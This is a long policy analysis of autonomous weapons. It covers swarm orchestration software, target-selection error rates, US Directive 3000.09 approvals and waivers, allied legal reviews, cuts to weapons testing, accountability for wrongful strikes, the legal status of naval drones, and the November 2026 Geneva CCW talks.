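Orchestration software lets one person direct a group of weapons. It divides up the search, assigns each target to a weapon and changes the plan when a weapon crashes or a target moves. In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize competition for orchestration software that can turn a commander's plain-language orders into instructions for a group. It has also requested $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy.

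In Ukraine, the company Swarmer sells software of this kind. According to press reports in 2025, a typical mission used one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The crew set the target area, and the drones worked out their route and which would drop its bombs first. Three people could run the mission instead of nine. The groups used in combat were much smaller than the swarms in company videos, although Swarmer had tested groups of up to 25 drones.

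As a group of munitions grows, human approval gradually becomes less specific. With one munition, a person can look at a truck and approve an attack on it. With five, the software can present a ranked list of trucks for the person to accept or reject. If 20 munitions each find a target within ten minutes, the operator has an average of 30 seconds for each decision, and less if several finds arrive together. With 50, the commander may approve an area, a period and a class of target, such as armoured vehicles in one valley until six in the evening. The software then chooses individual vehicles within those limits.

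In this last arrangement, the weapons are autonomous under the American directive because a class of target isn't a specific group. They would normally need senior review. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, says that cooperating weapons and wider areas of operation can leave users unsure exactly where or when an attack will take place. Users may also understand less about what could trigger one.

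Approving an area can still be restrictive if the limits are tight. If a civilian vehicle enters the valley every five minutes, two will enter during a ten-minute attack and 72 during a six-hour one. Shortening the attack therefore protects civilians without any improvement in the software. *Compliance by Design I*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, recommends building legal limits into weapons, for example with geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. Bode and Watts also want controls on area and duration. These limits are easier to test than a weapon's ability to recognise a civilian, but a geofence depends on the drone locating itself accurately, and an enemy may be jamming its navigation signals.

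### Are the weapons more accurate and more restrained?

Supporters of autonomy argue that it can make war less destructive. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says that because weapons have become more precise, an attack on one compound that would once have taken a couple of dozen aircraft and tens of thousands of pounds of bombs now takes a few weapons. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* argues more broadly that autonomous weapons can improve the ethical use of force. Software doesn't panic or want revenge, and a munition with nobody aboard can circle while its operators take another look.

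Most of the evidence for greater accuracy, including Bondar's estimate, concerns how often a weapon hits the chosen target. A higher hit rate helps protect people nearby, such as those in a house behind a targeted truck, but it doesn't protect refugees in the truck itself. As *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains, the critics' main objection is that software can't reliably distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones.

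The reliability of a machine's choice of target depends as much on the area where it operates as on its software. Suppose a program picks out 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for military ones.

| Trucks in the area | Military trucks selected | Civilian trucks selected | Share of selections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 10 civilian | 95 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
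| 100 military, 100 civilian | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 100 military, 900 civilian | 95 | 45 | 32% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the program as 95 percent accurate in all three places, yet its mistakes would be rare in an evacuated strip of front line, while almost a third of the trucks it selected on a road behind the front would be civilian. This difference is a strong argument against moving a program from one area to another without new tests, even if it performed well in the first.

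A person who checks each selection could remove many of these mistakes. But if the person accepted two thirds of the mistakes, as participants did with the robot's wrong advice in one of Holbrook's experiments, 30 of the 45 civilian trucks would still be hit. The number hit therefore depends heavily on how well the person checks, though the laboratory figure may not apply to trained operators.

The claim about restraint is harder to test, because nobody publishes how often a munition breaks off an attack to spare civilians. An operator with a good video link can do this. Software could too if it recognised a bystander, but as far as investigators could tell, the Zaporizhzhia drone searched only for targets. Human pilots on both sides have also hit civilians, sometimes apparently on purpose, so human control doesn't guarantee restraint either.

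There is fairly good evidence that software can complete an attack under jamming, but very little that it chooses targets as well as a person does. Ukraine has more reason than almost any other country to let software choose targets, because it is short of pilots and has years of combat video for training the software. Yet after the Bakhmut test became public, a Ukrainian commander said his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions.

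## Who must approve an autonomous weapon before it is fielded?

The United States allows weapons that choose their own targets, but senior Pentagon officials normally have to approve such a weapon twice, once before full development and again before troops receive it. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is exempt from this senior review but still needs tests and a legal review. Britain, Germany and Australia have no published equivalent of the two approvals. They rely mainly on legal reviews and broader rules for military technology.

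### What the American directive demands

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. Human judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander who understands how a munition behaves and decides when, where and why to launch it may meet the standard even if nobody sees the target before impact.

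Some flexibility is reasonable, because a gun that has seconds to stop a missile needs different supervision from a munition that circles over a road for an hour. But flexibility also makes the standard hard to fail. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule, and it both defines weapons that need no operator after activation and explains how to get them approved.

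The Pentagon's testing rules require testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts, which for a loitering munition would presumably mean jamming and decoys. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Testers also look for unexpected behaviour and check that engineers can reprogram the software quickly. The rules also cover semi-autonomous weapons and apply whatever type of contract the Pentagon uses.

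The directive sets no maximum error rate. Developers are supposed to "minimize" failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Two officials could therefore look at the same test results and disagree about whether the weapon had passed.

### Who signs, and when

For weapons that need senior review, three officials must approve each stage, so any one of them can block a weapon. A working group of specialists from across the Pentagon advises them.

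| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows for it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow for it |
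| Tests | Adequate plans exist | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions |
| Later faults | The design limits failures and their effects | Engineers can correct the software quickly, and someone monitors for new problems |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Laboratory work and field experiments before formal development don't need approval. For a major programme, formal development starts at Milestone B. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The definition expressly includes prototypes, so a service needs the second approval even for a weapon it calls experimental.

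The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at equipment
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jammers

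The service has to record why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, both before development and before fielding.

### A munition and a ship

A loitering munition like the Switchblade 600 is semi-autonomous because its operator marks a particular vehicle on the video before the munition dives, so the three officials don't have to approve it. The Army still has to test it, train its operators and complete a legal review. The munition remains semi-autonomous even if software finishes the dive after the link fails, although lawyers dispute whether such guidance should count as autonomy.

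Suppose the manufacturer adds a mode in which the munition searches a valley and attacks any tank it finds. A type of tank is not a "specific target group", so the munition is autonomous in that mode. The new version therefore needs both approvals, even if crews expect to use the old mode nearly all the time. A commander who received the new software before approval couldn't legitimately switch the mode on. However, the rule depends on commanders knowing which settings the officials approved.

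Suppose the Navy arms one of its new medium vessels and wants it to patrol a strait and attack any enemy missile boat it finds. None of the exemptions would apply, because the vessel would select targets from a general class and seek them out rather than defend itself.

At the first approval, officials would ask how the vessel will stay within its patrol area and how its design protects fishing boats and other ships. But the Navy is buying these vessels from companies that had already designed them, so it is unclear when formal development would begin. It would make sense to seek the first approval before engineers start adapting the targeting software. The timing of the second approval is clearer because it must come before the Navy uses the armed vessel in operations. If the vessel then lost contact with its operators and couldn't complete an attack within the approved limits, it would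 have to break off the attack because it couldn't receive further instructions.

The Navy wouldn't need senior review if the same vessel had only a gun that fired at drones attacking it, with an operator supervising. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that this exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". He argued that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. A navy could send a vessel close to enemy missile boats and let it fire at whatever threatened it, and it might attack much the same targets as the hunting vessel. The exemption's restriction to equipment targets offers little protection to people here, because missile boats have crews.

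### Waivers and the secret record

When there is an urgent military need, any official who takes part in the senior review can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive it. The waiver covers the special approvals. The directive's general requirements for tests and a legal review are in other sections, so they should still apply.

The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a copy of the provision in a database of AI laws, requires each notice to describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long the waiver will last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

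The provision also covers any directive that replaces the current one, so the Pentagon can't end the duty just by reissuing the policy. It could still make the duty almost meaningless by removing the senior review, which would leave nothing to waive. A separate law requires the secretary to report and explain changes to the directive within 30 days, so Congress should at least learn that the review had been removed.

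Thirty days is long enough for a weapon to be used in combat before Congress learns of the waiver. Discussing bills on military AI in general, John Ramming Chappell, an adviser at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that lawmakers should instead have to vote for a system before the military can use it. A required vote would be a much stronger check, but it would be slow in the emergencies for which waivers exist. Requiring the military to notify Congress before first use, except after a surprise attack, might be a workable compromise.

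The public can't tell how often the Pentagon uses either procedure. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed senior review. By 2023 officials were declining to comment, and DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that the department had revealed little about how it applies the directive. Congress should know more, because another law requires yearly reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The fiscal 2026 act added legal reviews to those reports.

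### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, the White House issued a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. It is unclear whether Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the deadline or what a new version would change. The procedure described above comes from the 2023 version.

The administration's main reason for annual reviews is the speed of AI development. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the reviews will help policy "keep pace with the rapidly advancing AI frontier." The memorandum also says the update should ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that the systems respect the chain of command. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated within six months and that the United States also has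 to respond to what its adversaries introduce.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could weaken tests and reviews, and so lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He pointed to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and asked whether anyone had analysed the risks.

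Gallego's most original argument is that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to American forces. That possibility would give an adversary a reason to cause such deaths deliberately, for example by feeding false data to a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this, whether it briefs allies when autonomous weapons are in their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June, but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

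Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that his team wrote the current version to adapt to new technology, and that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't hit their own troops, but they have less reason to insist on months of testing when the main danger is to civilians in another country, or when a war has made them short of weapons.

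The annual reviews seem like a good idea for software that changes every few weeks. The case for the 90-day deadline is weaker. Horowitz was assigned to update the directive in 2022, the new text came out in January 2023, and he described the changes as "relatively minor". A larger revision would probably take longer.

A revision could also broaden the policy. CSIS argues that the rules should treat software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when and what to strike as a weapon system, even if a separate drone or munition delivers the force. Under the current definitions, an operator who accepts a program's list of targets and sends a munition to each one is using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the program may have had more influence than the munition on who dies. But reviewing every program that contributes to targeting would take in a great deal of ordinary military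 software, so the Pentagon would have to decide which programs matter enough to review.

### The defence bill for 2027

The directive is Pentagon policy, which a defence secretary can change without a vote. Several members of Congress want to put its main rules into law. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the deployment of most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would prohibit three military uses of AI, including launching nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff proposed design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

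The Senate Armed Services Committee chose a more permissive approach in June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee's draft of the annual defence bill largely follows a proposal by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it would write the existing review process into law.

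It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Another provision, from Senator Mark Kelly, concerns "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

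The records and the database are probably the most valuable of these additions because investigators could use them to find out whether a wrong strike came from a bad order, a faulty sensor or a mistaken classification. But a munition usually destroys its computer when it explodes, so it would have to send its records to the operator first, which is difficult when the enemy is jamming the link. Jamming would also make the required manual control difficult. NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't define "appropriate" human judgment, so a future official could still interpret this central standard loosely.

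On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), based on its own bill and the one the House passed in July. The House published a version the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not settled all their differences. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and negotiators may have changed or dropped parts of the Senate committee's June draft. The House version's table of contents lists a section on "operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels" and another requiring test and training corridors for small drones.

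### The legal review

Most states must review any new weapon, autonomous or not. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty starts when a state studies or develops the weapon, and also applies to weapons bought from abroad. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

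The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can direct it at a specific military target. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know whether its software can distinguish lawful targets from civilians in the places where commanders plan to use it. They could approve a radar-seeking weapon for use at sea but reject it for use in a city.

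Each state reviews its own weapons. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct the reviews. The German defence ministry, the Australian Department of Defence and the American services use their own legal staff, and the Pentagon's general counsel takes part when an American weapon needs senior review. No international body checks the results. Governments rarely publish them, partly because they would reveal how a weapon works, so outsiders may be unable to tell a careful review from a superficial one.

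Software updates complicate legal review. A lawyer who reviews an artillery shell can rely on the next thousand shells behaving like the ones tested, but an update to a drone's recognition software could reduce its mistakes with tanks and increase its mistakes with tractors without changing how the drone looks. If a company releases a new version every month and full testing and legal review take three months, the lawyers will finish reviewing January's version when the troops already have April's.

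The American directive requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials considered. Reviewing every change would stop useful repairs, including those that make a weapon safer, but with no further reviews the original approval would soon apply to a version no longer in use. Smaller changes still need testing to show that safety features work, and the directive encourages automated tests.

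The word "substantially" gives a lot of discretion to the people who run the programme, who usually want to avoid delay. It would be better for the reviewers to approve limits in advance, such as a list of target types, a kind of terrain and a maximum error rate on a standard set of images. Engineers could then release any version that stayed within the limits, and a new target type would automatically go back to the lawyers. The standard images would need to be replaced regularly, because engineers could otherwise tune the software to pass the test without improving how it performs in the field.

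### Britain, Germany and Australia

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Australia's military partners use three different policy formulas, all based on the same law. The American formula is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Britain refers to "context-appropriate human involvement" and says it opposes weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. The two phrases are about equally vague, but Britain has developed a different procedure for applying its own.

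The Ministry of Defence published that procedure in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. It covers all military AI, from office software to weapons, throughout its life. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer responsible for AI, project teams assess the ethical risks, and the riskiest projects go to more senior officials or ministers. A British weapon also needs an Article 36 review, whether or not it uses AI.

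The American directive defines its scope by what a weapon does, while JSP 936 does so by the technology inside it. An old anti-radar munition that follows simple rules is clearly autonomous under the American definition, but it might not contain anything that British officials would call AI. JSP 936 can also cover software that only recommends targets, which the American directive largely does not cover. Britain has declined to adopt an official definition of an autonomous weapon, although a House of Lords committee recommended one in 2023.

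Germany has said for years that it rejects lethal weapons wholly removed from human control. Helsing says that a person stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions with its HX-2. Being in the loop is quite different from being on it, because a person on the loop may only watch and intervene. The published conditions for the HX-2 and the Virtus mostly concern cost, technical qualification and parliament's right to approve further orders. Parliament could use that right to ask about autonomy before each large order, which American legislators can't easily do for a single munition. Such questions matter more because of the contracts' "innovation clauses", since the software Germany receives in 2029 may do much more than the version it tested in 2026.

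Australia requires a legal review before a new weapon enters service. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2019, it called this review part of a "system of control" that runs from design and testing through training and orders to an evaluation after the operation. This approach suits software that changes, because a later control can catch what an earlier one missed. But the public can't see how Australia has applied these controls to the Ghost Shark, which is now being fitted for mines and loitering munitions. The Cove article offers draft procedures for individual units because the army's formal doctrine doesn't yet include any.

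### Who checks the tests?

All of these approvals depend on test results, and the people who run a programme have reasons to want good ones. Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. For autonomous weapons, the office also helps set testing standards and decide what data to collect after fielding.

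In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46: 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also cut its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The argument has some merit, because the services already run their own tests, and a second set of officials asking for more data can delay a weapon that troops need.

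Reed warned that the smaller office might not be able to oversee important programmes properly. It was responsible for more than 200 programmes, so the average per person rose from at least two to more than four, even before counting the lost contractors. The staff can examine fewer programmes or examine each one less closely. Critics also noted that the order came soon after the office had decided to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence project, although the Pentagon presented the cuts as an efficiency measure.

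Cheap drones were already likely to get less attention than expensive weapons. The office chooses which weapons to oversee outside the major programmes, and a small munition may never cost enough to count as one. If the office does not oversee a munition, the directive still requires the service to test it, but the testers may work for the same organisation that promised to deliver it quickly. Reuters, rather than a published test report, revealed the small-boat accidents of 2025.

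The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the test office's funding by another two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's June draft would make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The office could hardly do that job well with half its former staff and such a large budget cut.

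## Who answers for a strike, and under what international rules?

An autonomous weapon can pass every national approval and still be used unlawfully. The law of war applies to each attack, whether a person or software picked the target, and its duties fall on people and states. Most of the main rules are in Additional Protocol I, which also requires weapons reviews. The United States is not a party to that treaty but accepts many of these rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

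### The rules for an attack

Under the rule of distinction, forces may attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if they learn the target is civilian.

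Lawyers judge an attack by what those involved knew, or should have found out, at the time, so a strike that kills civilians is not always illegal. A munition is also not illegal just because nobody can recall it after launch. But a commander who expects jamming has to consider before launch what might change at the target once the link to the munition fails.

A state is responsible for violations of the laws of war by its armed forces, even when soldiers disobey orders, and owes compensation for the damage. Individuals can also go to prison for war crimes. Commanders are responsible for crimes they order, and for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent or punish.

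### A delivery van behind a barn

Suppose an operator marks an army truck on a loitering munition's video, and jamming cuts the link when the munition is two kilometres from the target. The truck drives behind a barn, a delivery van comes out, and the tracking software follows the van. About 70 seconds later the munition hits the van and kills three civilians.

The operator probably committed no crime. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and the operator meant to hit a truck. That would change if the operator had seen the van take the truck's place and let the attack continue while the link still worked. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness can be enough in the Galić case, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. An operator who ignored the unit's procedures could still face military discipline.

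The commander has more to explain, because they chose the weapon, the road and the time. Suppose the unit's records show that the software switches to the wrong vehicle in one of every 20 attacks after losing its link. If 40 munitions lose their links, the commander should expect about two to switch to the wrong vehicle, though nobody can predict which two. Feasible precautions might include waiting for a quieter time or setting the munition to abort whenever it loses sight of the truck. Failing to take such precautions could violate the law. But a criminal conviction would be difficult, because command responsibility applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a tracking error is not a crime.

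An official who approved the munition despite test results showing this fault could lose their job or face an inquiry. If the weapons reviewers ignored the fault, the state may also have breached its duty to review the weapon properly. Prosecutors would struggle to connect an approval signed two years earlier to three deaths on a particular road, especially if several officials signed it.

The maker could owe the government repairs or a refund under the contract, but the victims' families would find it hard to sue it. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from many claims over designs that the government had approved in reasonable detail. The protection doesn't cover a company that knew of a danger and failed to tell the government. A separate rule bars many claims arising from combat. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian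 airliner, killing 290 people. A federal appeals court relied on the combat rule in 1992 to dismiss a case against the United States and the makers of the ship's air-defence system.

That leaves the state, which is the easiest to hold responsible because nobody has to prove which of its employees made the mistake. But there still has to be a violation, and if everyone took all feasible precautions, the deaths may legally be an accident, for which the state owes nothing. A state can still choose to pay, as the United States did in 1996, when it agreed to give $61.8 million to the families of the airliner's Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

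### Does software create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be blamed for some decisions by autonomous weapons, because the programmers could not have predicted them, the commander did not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) made the legal version of the argument, citing the requirement of intent and the obstacles victims face in court.

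Military lawyers such as Charles Dunlap, a retired American general, reply that somebody always decides to field and launch the weapon. They argue that a commander who sends an unpredictable weapon down a busy road answers for that decision, just as one who shelled the road would. The parties to the UN's main convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2019 that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines."

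Existing law covers commanders who act recklessly, but it is much weaker when harm results from small, reasonable mistakes by many people. This can happen even when the weapon has no autonomy. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Analysts had watched the car for about eight hours, and people made every decision. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

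Autonomy would probably widen the existing gap, because more of the decisions that lead to a death would be made during programming and testing, by people whom military courts don't usually try. As a partial solution, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states pay for serious harm by autonomous weapons without proof that any individual was at fault. The families in the van would then have a claim even if no one had committed a crime, but few states seem eager to accept open-ended liability for their wartime accidents.

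### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries its national markings and has a commissioned officer in command. The ship must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline."

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship to have a disciplined crew, which its drafters surely imagined aboard. The US Navy's *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) accepts that an uncrewed vessel can be a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew controls it remotely. This fits the purpose of the definition, which is to make sure that somebody accountable to a government controls the weapons. It is less convincing if one officer supervises ten vessels that mostly run themselves, because it is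 then hard to say who the crew is.

Warship status matters in war because states agreed in 1856 to abolish privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. Under the *Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), written by a group of legal experts, only warships and military aircraft have the right to attack and capture ships at sea. The US Navy's new medium vessels could qualify as warships if naval officers control them. The Navy is also considering contractor-owned vessels, which could not qualify because they do not belong to the armed forces.

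The use of small explosive boats is easier to defend legally if they are treated as weapons rather than ships. If a Magura is a weapon, it no more needs a captain than a torpedo does, as long as the force that launches it has the right to attack. That right is harder to establish for Ukraine's security service, the SBU, than for its navy, because an opponent could deny that the SBU belongs to the armed forces. Whatever the boat's status, its operators are ashore, and their legal protection if captured depends on whether they count as combatants.

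On the high seas, the convention protects from seizure both warships and other ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. A navy's unarmed survey vessel should therefore be immune in peacetime even if lawyers deny that it is a warship. A leased vessel that a company both owns and operates has a weaker claim to immunity.

States have already argued over the seizure of naval drones. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater drone, a small glider, from the sea off the Philippines. The Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel, while China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to protect shipping. China returned the drone after five days, so the two states never had to settle whether such a glider is legally a vessel. Iran made a similar safety argument when it seized two Saildrones in 2022. In a war between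 two states, immunity would not protect either side's drones from the other, because each may attack or capture the other's naval vessels.

### Mines, torpedoes and weapons that wait

The oldest rules on weapons that attack without an operator apply at sea. A Hague convention of 1907 requires a drifting contact mine to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless if it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. States that lay mines must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping and announce the danger areas as soon as military needs allow.

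The convention refers to contact mines, whereas modern mines react to a ship's noise, magnetism or pressure. The *San Remo Manual* (1994), the standard expert restatement of the law of naval warfare, applies similar rules to modern mines. It requires states to announce live minefields unless the mines can detonate only against lawful military targets. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that the United States broke international law by mining Nicaraguan waters without warning shipping.

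These rules matter for the Orca and the Ghost Shark because their planned or displayed payloads include mines. Even if a state keeps these submarines secret, it still has a duty to warn neutral ships about any mines they lay. A state that relies on the exception for mines that strike only military targets would need good evidence that the mines' sensors can distinguish a warship from a ferry.

Ukraine's Toloka can wait for a target like a mine and then attack like a torpedo, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The safest reading is that it should disable itself when its patrol ends or soon after its operator loses control. But the 1907 convention's one-hour limit is hard to reconcile with a weapon meant to wait out of contact for days, and Russia never joined the convention. Disabling themselves also makes sense for explosive boats. One of Ukraine's early boats washed ashore near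 Sevastopol in September 2022, and a boat drifting with a few hundred kilograms of explosive is as dangerous to a fishing crew as a loose mine.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed new rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 for a review conference that was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty.

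Most participants wanted to negotiate a treaty on AI weapons. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Peru's ambassador, who chaired the CCW committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028.

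The size of the majority depends on what is counted. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts more than 70 states willing to negotiate from a text drafted by an expert group, up from 42 a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count, partly because it includes states that are only open to negotiating. Britain did not join a call by 50 states, including France and Germany, for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

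The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, as The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, with each state controlling its own weapons. Russia said existing law already covers autonomous weapons and the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests, according to Jurist, a legal news site. Both countries are developing these weapons, and their wish for more freedom to do so probably matters at least as much to their positions as the legal argument.

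The mandate weakened over the week. The wording below comes from Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which is detailed but openly critical of both countries.

| When | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" added as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
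| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions, and delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority gave way because they would otherwise have left without any agreement.

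The final wording commits states to draft a text through the existing expert group in 2027 and 2028, but not to adopt it or prohibit anything. The group will recommend whether the text should be a binding protocol or a non-binding document, and states will then decide. Russia or the United States can block agreement at either stage.

The new mandate is still a small advance on earlier ones. In 2021 the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to Human Rights Watch (2021). The 2023 mandate was for "a set of elements of an instrument", and the new one is for the instrument itself. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the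 lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026, and the UN's disarmament chief described the result as a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

Even if the group finishes on time and all states accept a protocol, they would still have to ratify it. The CCW's last new protocol, on explosive remnants of war, took three years from adoption to entry into force. At that pace, binding rules would take effect around 2031 or later. By then Germany should have received its first several thousand loitering munitions, and the US Navy its first 30 medium vessels.

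### Would a binding treaty help?

Supporters of a treaty say that governments wrote the existing rules for people, who can notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a truck is full of children. They want limits that a commander can apply before launch, such as a maximum area and duration. Guterres and the Red Cross's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, also object in principle to machines targeting humans. *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that they called this "a moral red line" in an August appeal.

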